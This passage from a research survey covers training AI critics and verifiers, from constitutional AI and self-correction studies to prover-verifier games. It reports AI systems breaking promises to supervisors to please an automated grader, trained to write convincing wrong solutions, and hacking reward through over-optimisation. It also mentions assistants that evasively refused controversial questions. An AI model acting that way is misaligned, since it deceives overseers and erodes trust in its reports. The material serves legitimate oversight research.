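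Zhang and colleagues also identify a weakness in multiplying rewards. When the verdict is wrong, the product is zero however good the reasons are, so a weak critic learns little about locating flaws early in training. Training on verdicts and boxes as separate tasks raised accuracy from 66.1% to 66.8% for one model and from 67.1% to 68.0% for another. DeepSeek's graded marks should reduce the problem, because a mark that is off by 0.5 still earns half the score reward.

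*ProofVerifier* (2026) checks only how the critic's reasoning is written. A separate model cancels the critic's reward if the reasoning contains repeated phrases, self-interruptions or an abrupt verdict with little justification. This helped keep training stable, but it would not stop a critic from inventing a flaw and describing it fluently.

In the contest run by Marro and colleagues, the critic must prove its objections. This applies even when it objects to the question itself, which it can do, for instance, by giving two incompatible readings of it. Requiring evidence for every objection should exclude most invented flaws, but also any real ones the critic cannot demonstrate.

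### Who checks the last checker?

A meta-verifier can also be wrong, and so could a third model that checked it. Shao and colleagues argue that reviewing reported flaws is easier than finding them, and that models learn to do it from fewer examples. This is plausible for invented flaws but not for missed ones, because a checker would have to search the whole proof again to find those.

A critique can also mislead its checker. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes judge models that reject a correct answer after constructing a plausible but false derivation. It attributes these rejections to faulty reasoning, and judges' acceptance of wrong answers to too little reasoning.

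Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether criticism gets easier at each level. They gave 32 graduates multiple-choice tests of 64 questions. Some people answered alone, others saw two earlier answers with their reasoning, and others also saw two critiques of those answers. At every level, the person gave their own final answer. The last column shows the best result from simply taking a majority vote among answers or critiques, with about the same total effort as the critique of critiques:

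| Test | Answering alone | Critique | Critique of critiques | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 86.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Visual puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 78.1% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 84.9% |

Accuracy rose at every level of criticism, and people usually needed no more time. But criticism clearly beat voting only in mathematics. On the other tests, its advantage was at most one question out of 64. A third level of criticism, tried on two of the tests, beat voting by 2.6 and 3.9 points.

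The pattern was less regular when people judged critiques written by Qwen2.5 models on questions too hard for most of them. Going from critiques to critiques of critiques helped in three of four comparisons, but one level further hurt in three of four. With the larger model on mathematics, people scored 43.8% alone, then 68.8%, 70.3% and 65.6% at the successive levels.

Models judging their own critiques gained little. When Qwen2.5-14B saw one right and one wrong answer, it ended up with the right one 55.5% of the time. After two further levels of criticism, the figure was 52.3%. When both answers were wrong, it almost never found a right answer at any level. These were small models from before 2025 with no special training in critique, so newer ones may do better. The experiments test DeepSeek's assumption only indirectly, because they measured whether the final answer was right, not whether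 anyone recognised an invented flaw.

*Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of models that judge other models' judgements, argues that adding layers of judges has limited value. The models have similar biases, and a higher layer mostly checks whether a judgement is consistent rather than true.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) gives a theoretical version of this objection. Any evaluator can tell only some cases apart, and confirming that its distinctions are good enough would take a sharper evaluator. The argument doesn't require an infinite chain of evaluators, since even a chain of three ends with one that nobody has certified.

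*Grading the Graders* (2026) answers that a chain of judges can end at something other than a judge, such as a definition, an agreed standard or the small core program of a formal proof checker. Each settles only the questions it covers. DeepSeek's chain ended at mathematicians' ratings of proofs and critiques. Once the marking was automated, the critic learned from newer, harder proofs, of which mathematicians had marked only those in the quality checks.

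## How does a trained critic differ from constitutional AI and prompted self-critique?

People often group trained critics with constitutional AI and prompted self-critique. In both of these methods a model criticises its own answers, but neither is designed to make the model a better critic. In constitutional AI, developers have a model criticise and revise its answers under written principles, then train a generator on the revisions. In prompted self-critique, a model criticises and revises its answer while somebody is using it, without any training.

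### Constitutional AI step by step

Anthropic had earlier trained an assistant on human ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness. Raters tended to reward evasive answers to harmful requests, so the assistant often refused controversial questions with a stock phrase. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted an assistant that would explain its objections instead. They kept the human ratings of helpfulness but replaced the human ratings of harm with a short list of written principles, the "constitution".

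The first stage produces examples of harmless answers:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a request designed to draw out something harmful.
2. The researchers pick one of 16 principles at random and ask the model to criticise its answer under it.
3. They ask the model to rewrite the answer in light of the critique.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 with newly drawn principles until they have four revisions.
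5. They attach each revision to the original request, leave out the critique, and fine-tune a pretrained model on the results, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.

In the paper's example, a user wants help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app it made up, called VeryEasyHack. The model is then asked how this answer is harmful, unethical or illegal. It replies that hacking somebody's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law, then rewrites its answer to advise against it and warn of legal trouble. The training example pairs the user's question with the rewritten answer and omits the first answer and the critique, so a model fine-tuned on it learns to give the advice straight away.

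Bai and colleagues did this for 182,831 requests, most of them written by a model, which gave about 730,000 revisions.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful request. A feedback model, usually one with no training beyond pretraining, reads both answers and a principle, such as choosing what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say. It then answers a multiple-choice question about which one fits the principle better. The researchers rescale the probabilities it gives to A and B so that they sum to 1, for example from 0.45 and 0.15 to 0.75 and 0.25, and use the results as the training target. A reward model learns from these comparisons and from 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. The rest of the stage is the same as in RLHF.

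This stage normally involves no critique. In one variant, the feedback model reasoned in writing before it chose, but the researchers used only the choice. The written reasoning pushed the model's probabilities close to 0% or 100%, and the researchers got better results by limiting them to between 40% and 60%.

Crowdworkers judged the finished models more harmless than models trained on human ratings of harm. The finished models were also almost never evasive, but with too much training they became preachy. Some told users "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to questions about racism.

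### Revising without a critique

Bai and colleagues also tried skipping the critique and asking directly for a revision. Revisions based on a critique were less harmful than direct ones when the model was small, but the advantage was too slight to notice in large models, although it never disappeared. The researchers read critiques by their largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, and found that some were reasonable but many were inaccurate or overstated. The revisions were still usually less harmful than the original answers.

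The request for a revision already tells the model to remove anything harmful, unethical or illegal, so a large model can follow it without a good critique. A poor critique would be a much bigger problem for a person relying on it to judge the answer. The scores in this comparison came from a reward model that saw only the revisions, so they don't measure how accurate the critiques were.

Bai and colleagues kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning easier to follow and help it notice subtler harms. They mentioned training models to imitate the explanations people give when evaluating answers, as Saunders and colleagues had done that year, but left it for future work.

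### The promise of Self-Refine

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) involves no training. It prompts one model to write an answer, then to give specific feedback on it, and then to rewrite it using the feedback. The model can repeat the last two steps up to four times. In one example, a program adds the numbers from 1 to n in a loop. The model writes feedback that this is slow, suggests the formula n(n + 1)/2, and then rewrites the program to use it.

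Madaan and colleagues reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points across seven tasks and three OpenAI models, but some of that gain comes from the scoring. For dialogue, judges compared the original reply with the revised one, and each version's score was the share of comparisons it won. GPT-4's revised replies won 74.6% and its original replies 25.4%, which counts as a gain of 49.2 points. This shows a clear preference for the revised replies, but it isn't comparable with a 49-point rise in accuracy.

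The method barely improved accuracy on school mathematics. GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1%, ChatGPT went from 74.8% to 75.0%, and GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good in 94% of cases, though about a quarter of its answers were wrong. The gain rose above 5 points when an outside source told the model whether its answer was incorrect.

How much the feedback itself helped also varied a lot. When GPT-3.5 invented acronyms, it scored 41.6 with no revision, 48.0 when it revised without feedback, 54.0 with generic feedback and 56.4 with specific feedback. Revision alone therefore accounted for 6.4 of the 14.8 points gained with specific feedback. When ChatGPT rewrote reviews to reverse their sentiment, however, it scored 0 without feedback and 43.2 with it. *Reward Engine* (2026) uses a method that builds and tests evaluators, but it still warns that prompting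 a model again can by itself produce gains that researchers credit to critique.

### What the answer key contributed

Later in 2023, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, looked at why some studies had found large gains on reasoning tasks. Two earlier methods, RCI and Reflexion, had used the correct answers to decide when to stop. If the first answer was right, the model never got the chance to spoil it. Huang and colleagues ran self-correction with and without this help, for up to two rounds:

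| Model and test | First answer | Revised, with answer key | Revised twice, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, multi-step facts | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, multi-step facts | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

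Each GPT-4 test used only 100 or 200 questions, so the smaller drops could be due to chance, but the overall pattern is hard to explain that way.

An answer key can raise accuracy substantially without any critique. The common-sense questions have five options. Suppose that whenever the first answer is wrong, the model guesses at random among the other four, and if that fails, guesses again from the remaining three. It would find the right option half the time, which would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%. The actual result was 89.7%.

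Huang and colleagues conclude that the models cannot reliably judge whether their own reasoning is correct. On school mathematics, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time. When it changed an answer, it more often spoiled a right one than fixed a wrong one. On the common-sense test, the wrong options tend to look somewhat relevant, so asking the model to review its answer can push it towards one of them. Similarly, CTRL's untrained self-critique damaged nearly as many programs as it repaired.

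The wording of the request also mattered. After two rounds of self-critique, Llama-2's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 62.0% to between 30.5% and 41.5%, depending on the prompt, while GPT-4-Turbo's fell only slightly, from 91.5% to 90% or 91%.

Huang and colleagues also found that a weak first prompt had made self-correction look more effective than it was. In one Self-Refine task, ChatGPT had to write a sentence containing a long list of given concepts. Its score rose from 44.0 to 67.0 after self-correction, but the feedback prompt explained the task better than the first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 before any self-correction, and self-correction lowered that to 75.1.

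Prompted critique also requires the model to generate extra answers. A debate in which copies of ChatGPT criticised one another scored 83.0% on school mathematics using nine responses, while a majority vote among nine separate answers scored 88.2%.

### When does self-correction work?

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of work up to May 2024, tried to reconcile the conflicting results. Its main criticism is that researchers had mixed up different claims. A model that improves on a weak first attempt may not be able to improve on its best one, and a model that improves with a search engine may not be able to find its own mistakes unaided. Neither result shows that self-correction works better than using the same computation for something else, such as voting.

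Sorted this way, the studies contained no reliable evidence that prompting alone lets a model correct its own best answers in general. Some tasks are exceptions because their answers are unusually easy to check. For example, a model that lists politicians born in New York can check each name separately. Self-correction also worked when a reliable tool, such as a program that runs code, supplied the feedback, or when developers had trained the model for it, often on more than 100,000 examples.

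Kamoi and colleagues argue that the bottleneck in self-correction is writing the feedback, because models can usually improve an answer once they have reliable criticism of it. This is a good argument for training critics.

The survey lists constitutional AI among its unfair tests of self-correction because the model wasn't told to avoid harm in its first answer. That instruction might have worked as well as the critique. I take the objection seriously as a point about self-correction, but it matters less for constitutional AI as a training method, which Bai and colleagues judged by how the final model behaved.

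### Training a model to correct itself

Researchers at Google DeepMind tried to train a model to correct its own errors, which prompting had failed to achieve. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash two attempts at each competition mathematics problem. Between attempts, they always gave it the same instruction, that there might be an error and it should correct any it found.

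Fine-tuning the model to imitate corrections, using wrong solutions paired with right ones, taught it to repair the kinds of mistakes in the training set but made it worse at repairing the new ones it made itself. When the training set also included pairs in which both solutions were right, the model stopped making any changes that affected its accuracy.

Ordinary reinforcement learning had a related problem. A model can earn full reward by fixing its first answer, or by giving the best first answer it can and then repeating it. The second habit is easier to learn. Their method, SCoRe, works against this in two stages. The first rewards only the second attempt, with a penalty that keeps the first attempt close to what the original model would write. The second rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for progress:

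total reward = r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and α sets the size of the bonus. With α = 2, fixing a wrong answer earns 3, being right twice earns 2, and spoiling a right answer costs 1. Taken literally, this pays a model to blunder first and then recover. That does not seem to have happened, since accuracy on the first attempt rose:

| Method | First attempt | Second attempt | Repaired | Damaged |
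|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Self-Refine prompts | 52.8% | 51.8% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| Imitating wrong–right pairs | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

SCoRe training changed the effect of a second attempt from a loss of 11.2 points to a gain of 4.4. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 came from correcting more wrong answers.

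SCoRe's advantage over simpler training was also small. A model trained only to get its first attempt right scored 61.8% on that attempt, 2.6 points below SCoRe's score after two attempts. Self-correction did combine well with voting. Voting on 32 solutions per problem added 7.4 points, while drawing 16, correcting each one and then voting added 10.5.

SCoRe does not train the model to state what was wrong with its first attempt. In one example, the first attempt correctly computes 4 × 6 × 8 = 192 but gives the remainder after division by 7 as 1. The second attempt replaces 8 with its remainder, 1, gets 24, and correctly answers 3, but it never mentions the faulty division.

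### Standing firm under criticism

A model that revises too readily may abandon a correct answer when a user questions it. *ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains models to handle this, using multiple-choice questions in chemistry, biology and earth science. After the model answers, it receives a stock comment that challenges the answer, asks for a check or expresses approval. The comment doesn't reveal the right answer, and its tone is random, so the model cannot learn that criticism means it should change its mind. The critic here is a template, despite the paper's use of the term "critic reasoning", and training changes the model that receives the comment.

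The reward depends on both answers:

| First answer → second answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong → right | 1 |
| Right → right | 0.6 |
| Wrong → wrong | −0.1 |
| Right → wrong | −1 |

The model's reward is 1.6 lower if it changes a right answer to a wrong one than if it keeps the right answer. Correcting a wrong answer earns 1.1 more than leaving it wrong. The penalty for leaving an answer wrong is deliberately small. When Xu and colleagues raised it to 0.4, the model corrected fewer wrong answers and changed more right answers to wrong ones.

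Average accuracy after the comment rose from 38.15% to 51.49% for Qwen3.5-4B and from 45.40% to 55.59% for Qwen3.5-9B. Rewarding only the final answer left Qwen3.5-9B at 45.03%.

Part of the gain, however, comes from a separate model that reads the candidate answers at the end, reasons briefly and picks one. Xu and colleagues present this step as a way to tidy up the final answer, but its effect was much larger. For the 9B model, it raised the share of questions repaired from 8.11% to 13.54% and the share damaged from 1.68% to 4.58%. Accuracy without it was 53.00%, which is the better measure of what the reward achieved. The full system damages more right answers than the untrained model, which damaged 2.68%, but is still more accurate because it repairs many more.

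### Have reasoning models changed the verdict?

Most of the negative results concern models from 2023, before developers began training reasoning models to write out their reasoning at length before they answer. In a later addition to their survey, Kamoi and colleagues point to OpenAI's o1, whose training was meant to teach it to recognise its mistakes and refine its thinking. Models can now correct themselves while producing a single answer, before the user sees anything.

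Models have some ability to correct their own reasoning. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) inserted errors into models' reasoning and found that the models often recovered, including those with no special training in reasoning. But Wu and colleagues showed with four-digit multiplication that inserted errors can be much easier for a model to notice than its own.

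Asking a model to review its answer still seems to achieve little. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the untrained Qwen3.5-9B gained an average of 0.11 points when it reconsidered its answers, and the 4B version lost about 1 point. The much larger Qwen3-max gained 1.0 point in chemistry and 0.8 in earth science but lost 2.3 in biology, where it corrected 4.65% of answers and changed 6.98% from right to wrong. These changes are far smaller than GPT-3.5's drop on common-sense questions, though the tests differ. Newer models seem less likely to lose accuracy when they review their answers, but not much better at finding their mistakes.

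Two other papers from 2026 support this. *More Yap Less Meaning* found the same pattern of self-correction in small reasoning models as in small models trained only to follow instructions. *Beyond Output Critique* calls unaided self-feedback brittle and mostly suited to large models. Its remedy is to have the model first write an abstract description of the task, then use it to guide the revision. Smaller models can use a description written by a larger one.

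Whether self-correction helps still depends on the task. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) studies tasks where a model can check an answer for consistency or against explicit constraints, which is where Kamoi and colleagues would expect self-correction to succeed. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) found that performance stabilizes over repeated self-correction on many tasks, as the model becomes less uncertain. This convergence is useful for removing offensive language, but on a mathematics problem a model can become just as certain of a wrong answer.

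The old verdict should therefore be narrowed. Training can teach a model to correct itself, but there is still little evidence that simply asking a reasoning model to critique its answer improves it much. None of these tests settles the question for the strongest models of late 2026.

### How laboratories use written principles now

Anthropic still trains its Claude models with a constitution, but it has replaced the 2022 principles, which were short instructions for spotting harm. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduces a long document that sets out the character and values the company wants Claude to have, and why. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that to use good judgement in new situations, models need to understand why they should behave in certain ways. According to *Claude's Constitution*, the document has final authority over the company's other guidance for Claude,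 though some specialised models do not fully fit it.

The constitution's role in training has also grown. Anthropic says Claude uses it to produce several kinds of training data, including material that teaches the constitution, conversations where it might apply, responses in line with its values, and rankings of possible responses. The responses and rankings correspond to the two stages of the 2022 method. Fortune still describes that method as one in which the model critiques and revises its own answers, but Anthropic does not specify in its list whether Claude writes a critique before producing the responses.

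In *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who helped write the constitution, gives a personal view of how developers use such documents. They can give one to a model as instructions, but Carlsmith considers its use in creating and grading training data more important. In related research, Anthropic trained models on synthetic stories and other documents, some of which discuss who Claude is. This training teaches the model about the intended character without criticizing its answers.

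Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, uses self-critique more directly as a reward. Its *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a system for tasks such as creative writing, where no test can determine the right answer. K2 writes several responses, compares them in pairs using a set of rubrics, and ranks them. Some rubrics describe general values, some apply to particular kinds of request, and some are meant to stop the model from gaming the reward. DigitalOcean, a cloud computing company, lists clarity among the general values and a ban on opening with praise among the rules against gaming.

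Unlike the feedback model in constitutional AI, K2's judge is trained. It starts with examples of preferences from humans and other sources, and Moonshot keeps updating it during reinforcement learning with results from tasks that have checkable answers. Moonshot hopes that better judgement in mathematics or coding will carry over to essays. That is plausible, but the description of the method includes no measurement of it, and proofs and poems have different kinds of flaws. K2's "critic" mainly ranks answers, so it is closer to a reward model than to CriticGPT.

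*Reward Engine*, from October 2026, takes the opposite approach to keeping a judge reliable. It tests the judge against counterexamples, checks that each repair does not break cases the judge already handled, and then freezes the judge during use. DeepSeek's reward for honest self-assessment comes closer to training a true self-critic, because a second model checks whether the reported flaws are real.

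The approaches differ as follows:

| Approach | Who writes the critique | What training changes | Source of the standard | Use of the critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT | A separate critic | The critic | Human ratings, informed by planted bugs | Helps people judge code |
| CTRL | A separate critic | The critic | Unit tests | Guides a revision |
| Constitutional AI, first stage | The generator, when prompted | A new generator | Written principles, as the model interprets them | Helps produce training data, then discarded |
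| Constitutional AI, second stage | Nobody; a model picks the better answer | A reward model, then the generator | Written principles for harm, people for helpfulness | None |
| Self-Refine | The generator, when prompted | Nothing | The model's own judgement | Guides a revision |
| SCoRe | Nobody | The generator | Known answers or tests | None |
| ReCrit | A fixed template | The generator | Known answers | Prompts the model to recheck |
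| Kimi K2 | The generator, mainly as rankings | The generator and its judging | Rubrics, plus tasks with checkable answers | Supplies the reward |

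## What happens when critic and generator are trained together?

CTRL and Caddie each trained a critic while keeping the generator fixed. Developers usually keep improving the generator too, which changes the errors it makes. A critic that was useful at the start may miss many of the later errors.

### Why a fixed critic goes stale

Suppose a generator makes 100 errors in a batch of work. The critic catches 90% of the 60 errors of one kind and 10% of the 40 errors of another, so its recall is 58%. The generator learns from the critiques, and the first kind falls to 6 errors while the second stays at 40. The critic has not changed, but its recall falls to about 20% because most of the remaining errors are of the kind it usually misses.

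In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call this problem critic staleness. They trained Qwen3-4B as an agent in four simulated environments: an online shop, a household, a science laboratory and a search task. They collected failed attempts from early, middle and late in training and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a short diagnosis of each. In the shop and the search task, the diagnoses formed compact clusters that shifted substantially during training. In the other two environments, errors were more varied and some persisted throughout, but the most common ones still changed.

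The problem gets worse if the critic's approval is also the generator's reward, because the generator is then rewarded for errors that the critic misses. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes the general pattern. Any evaluator reduces what developers want to a simple score, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can score the same. High scores usually go with good work early in training, but further training pushes the generator towards answers unlike those the evaluator learned from, and the score becomes a poor guide to their quality.

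In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) deliberately produced this kind of over-optimisation. In one experiment, they rewarded a generator only for a verifier's score on its solutions to school mathematics problems, and kept training until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct. They then trained a new verifier on a mixture that included solutions from that run, and the next generator usually needed more training before its accuracy fell that low.

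A generator may also learn to seek its grader's approval in general. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the automated grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

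The late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Across a wider set of coding tasks, the model also increasingly chose what the grader rewards as training went on, though the strength of the trend varied.

The grader in these documents was not a critic, but a critic has the same role when its verdict supplies the reward. A generator that tracks what its grader rewards is more likely to find what the critic misses. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, this generator behaves just like one that follows the developers' wishes, so training scores would not distinguish the two.

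### Updating both models together

The obvious remedy is to keep training the critic alongside the generator. ECHO, the method of Li and colleagues, updates both at every training step:

1. The agent attempts a task, and an external scorer rates the attempt.
2. The critic reads the attempt and its score, then writes eight critiques.
3. The agent tries again with each critique, and the scorer rates the eight new attempts.
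4. The algorithm updates the agent using the new scores, and the critic using the improvement that followed each critique.

If the score goes from s₀ to s₁ on a scale of 0 to 1, the critic's reward is:

r = ln((1.1 − s₀) / (1.1 − s₁))

Raising a score from 0.10 to 0.15 earns a reward of 0.05, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.29. The idea is that the last flaws in a good attempt are the hardest to find. However, the algorithm then compares rewards only within each group of eight critiques and rescales them, which should remove most of the difference between good and bad starting points and leave extra credit for the best revisions in each group. The extra credit still seems to help, since rewarding plain improvement instead lowered the score in the shop from 90.0 to 86.7 and in the laboratory from 82.9 to 78.6.

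Li and colleagues compared ECHO with training the agent without a critic and with a frozen one. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

| Environment | No critic | Frozen critic | Critic updated with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop | 82.37 | 83.60 | 90.03 |
| Household | 87.50 | 85.75 | 91.25 |
| Laboratory | 79.14 | 68.58 | 82.88 |
| Search | 33.25 | 40.25 | 47.25 |

In the household and laboratory environments, the agent did worse with the frozen critic than with no critic. With a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, this happened only in the laboratory. Li and colleagues suspect that the agent followed irrelevant diagnoses from the critic too closely.

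Staleness may not be the whole explanation. The frozen critic seems to have had no training in critique, so it may have been poor from the start. The learning curve for the shop, however, fits staleness, because the frozen critic looked useful there early on and fell behind later.

The critiques also became more specific. In the shop, the share offering only general guidance fell from 62% to 9%, while the share identifying a precise error or decision rose from 13% to 42%. Late in training, retrying with a critique raised the agent's score by 7.54 points, compared with 0.23 for retrying without one. But the critic's instructions limited it to one or two general suggestions and told it not to mention details of the attempt, so its output was closer to coaching than to CriticGPT's comments on particular lines of code. Training took about 15% longer than without a critic.

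*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* alternates more slowly between training the critic and training the generator. It covers creative writing and research reports, where no oracle exists, so a judge model, gpt-oss-120B, supplies the critic's reward. In each of three rounds, the critic first trains on 2,000 prompts while the generator stays fixed. The generator then revises its own answers using the updated critic's advice, and the judge compares the revisions with the originals without seeing the critiques. Finally, the generator trains on 2,000 pairs in which the revision was better, so that it learns to write the improved version directly.

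On WritingBench, a writing benchmark, the generator Qwen3-8B improved as follows:

| Critic used in training the generator | Score |
|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 72.33 |
| Frozen gpt-oss-120B | 75.41 |
| Trained 8B critic, then frozen | 75.96 |
| 8B critic updated over three rounds | 76.72 |

Three students compared answers from the last two versions on 50 prompts. Most of them preferred the version with the updated critic on 36 prompts and the other version on five.

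Most of the gain came without any critic training. The frozen 120B model accounts for 3.08 of the 4.39 points, and updating the critic over three rounds added only 0.76 points to what the frozen 8B critic achieved. Some of that 0.76 may come from the generator's training rather than a better critic, because the generator also trained in three rounds, each time on revisions of its latest answers. A run with three generator rounds and an unchanged critic would separate the two effects.

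Another experiment shows more directly that a critic should fit its generator. The researchers trained three critics from the same starting model, each to advise a different generator, and used all three to train Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B reached 74.62 with the critic trained for Llama-3.2-3B, 75.08 with the one for Qwen3-4B, and 75.96 with its own. A mismatched critic therefore kept well over half of its value. An older version of a generator probably differs less from the current one than Llama does from Qwen, so a slightly out-of-date critic may lose little.

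In both of these schemes, the critic's and generator's rewards rise together, so neither model is rewarded for exposing flaws the critic misses. A scheme with opposed rewards does reward one of the models for finding those flaws.

### Why the verifier should commit first

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) bases its game on an idea from complexity theory, in which a weak but trustworthy verifier checks proofs from a powerful prover that may cheat. The prover always argues for "yes", and the verifier tries to give the right answer.

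In one task, the verifier had to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the sign's location, and the verifier learned to look there. If the image had no plus sign, the prover sent the location of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier rejected the patch.

A good verifier in this game is both complete and sound. It is complete if some prover can convince it whenever the true answer is "yes", and sound if no prover can convince it when the answer is "no". Whether training produces such a verifier depends on which player chooses its strategy first and on when the problem appears.

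If the prover goes first, its best strategy is to send messages that carry no information about the answer, because the verifier will learn to use any information they do carry. Anil and colleagues call this strategy "flood-the-zone", after the disinformation tactic. Suppose that half the answers are "yes" and that the prover's loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the verifier gives to "yes". If the prover always sends the same message, p is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If its messages let the verifier say 90% when the answer is "yes" and 10% when it is "no", the average loss rises to 1.20.

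A different failure occurs if the verifier sees the problem before it chooses a strategy. It can then always answer "yes" or always answer "no", whichever is correct for that problem, and never learn to check anything. If the prover and verifier choose their strategies at the same time, before the problem appears, reliable checking is a stable outcome. But a verifier that ignores the prover is also stable, because neither side can establish a useful form of proof alone.

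These failures disappear when the verifier commits to a rule first, before the problem appears. The prover then cannot influence the standard of proof it must meet, and the verifier must choose a standard that accounts for a prover that will exploit any weakness. Anil and colleagues proved that the equilibria of this version are exactly the complete and sound ones, provided that a complete and sound rule is available to the verifier.

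Their trained verifier also remained reliable when they froze it and optimised the prover's messages to convince it. A fixed verifier is therefore safe if it has no weaknesses to exploit. That is realistic when the verifier has to look for a plus sign at a given location, but not when a language model has to follow an argument in ordinary prose.

### A prover that tries to deceive

Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI applied the game to language models in 2024. Their prover, a model from the GPT-4 family, solved school mathematics problems in one of two roles, set by its prompt. In the "helpful" role, it earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earned reward for wrong solutions that convinced the verifier. The verifier was a much smaller model, pretrained with about a thousandth of the prover's compute in the main experiment. It scored each solution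 but wrote no critique.

Each round began with training the verifier, as the theory recommends. It learned to score correct solutions above wrong ones, where known answers determined which solutions were correct. The prover then trained against this verifier, which stayed fixed. In the next round, both models restarted from their original state, but the verifier's training examples now included solutions from earlier provers.

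The prover's reward depended on how a solution scored relative to others for the same problem. If a wrong solution scored 2 points above average, the sneaky prover would earn +2 for it and the helpful prover would earn −2. Any solution that did not beat the average earned −1 in either role, so a solution had to be more convincing than average before its correctness affected the reward.

Kirchner and colleagues found that the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find convincing wrong solutions. They also trained separate attackers against each verifier, using three different rewards. After the first round, none of the attackers could beat a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size within 8,000 training steps. The verifier a thousandth of the prover's size stayed vulnerable to two of the three attacks until round 4.

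The game also affected how well contractors could judge a solution within 45 seconds. When the researchers trained a prover only for correct answers, its solutions became long and eventually almost unreadable, and contractors judged them more slowly and less accurately. With the game, the helpful prover solved many more problems by the end than at the start, and its solutions remained as easy to judge. The sneaky prover's solutions became harder to judge, although this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

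The prover trained in the game wrote readable solutions but solved about 60% of problems, compared with 80% for the one trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax".

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, proposed dividing the work to avoid the loss. They first train a solver only for correctness. A second model, the translator, then rewrites the solution so that a verifier can check it, but must keep the solver's answer. The translator's sneaky counterpart argues for wrong answers, and is given the right answer so that it can avoid it. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right, the translator 56.9%, and a prover trained in the ordinary game only 22.3%.

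The accuracies match almost perfectly because the translator is designed to copy the solver's answer. It must do so even when the solver is wrong, as it was for 43% of problems, so the system is useful only if the verifier rejects those wrong answers. Kim and Lee did not test whether people could check the translations more easily, though they observed that the translations became shorter and better structured. They also acknowledge that the ordinary prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of its low score.

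### One model plants errors and another hunts them

*SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a game between two copies of Qwen2.5-7B to train a critic that explains its verdicts. One copy inserted errors, as contractors did for CriticGPT, by turning a correct step in a mathematical solution into a wrong one. The other, the critic, read the solution up to that step and wrote a short critique with a verdict. If the critic caught the error, it earned +1 and its opponent −1. If it missed the error, the rewards were reversed.

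The game needs a way to confirm that an altered step is wrong. Chen and colleagues had another model finish the solution several times from each version of the step. They counted the alteration as an error only if at least 75% of attempts from the original step succeeded and none from the altered step did. The critic also had to judge unaltered correct steps, so it could not win by objecting to everything.

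The table shows the average of the percentage of correct steps that the critic approved and the percentage of wrong steps that it caught. Guessing would score 50%.

| Test | Before the game | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
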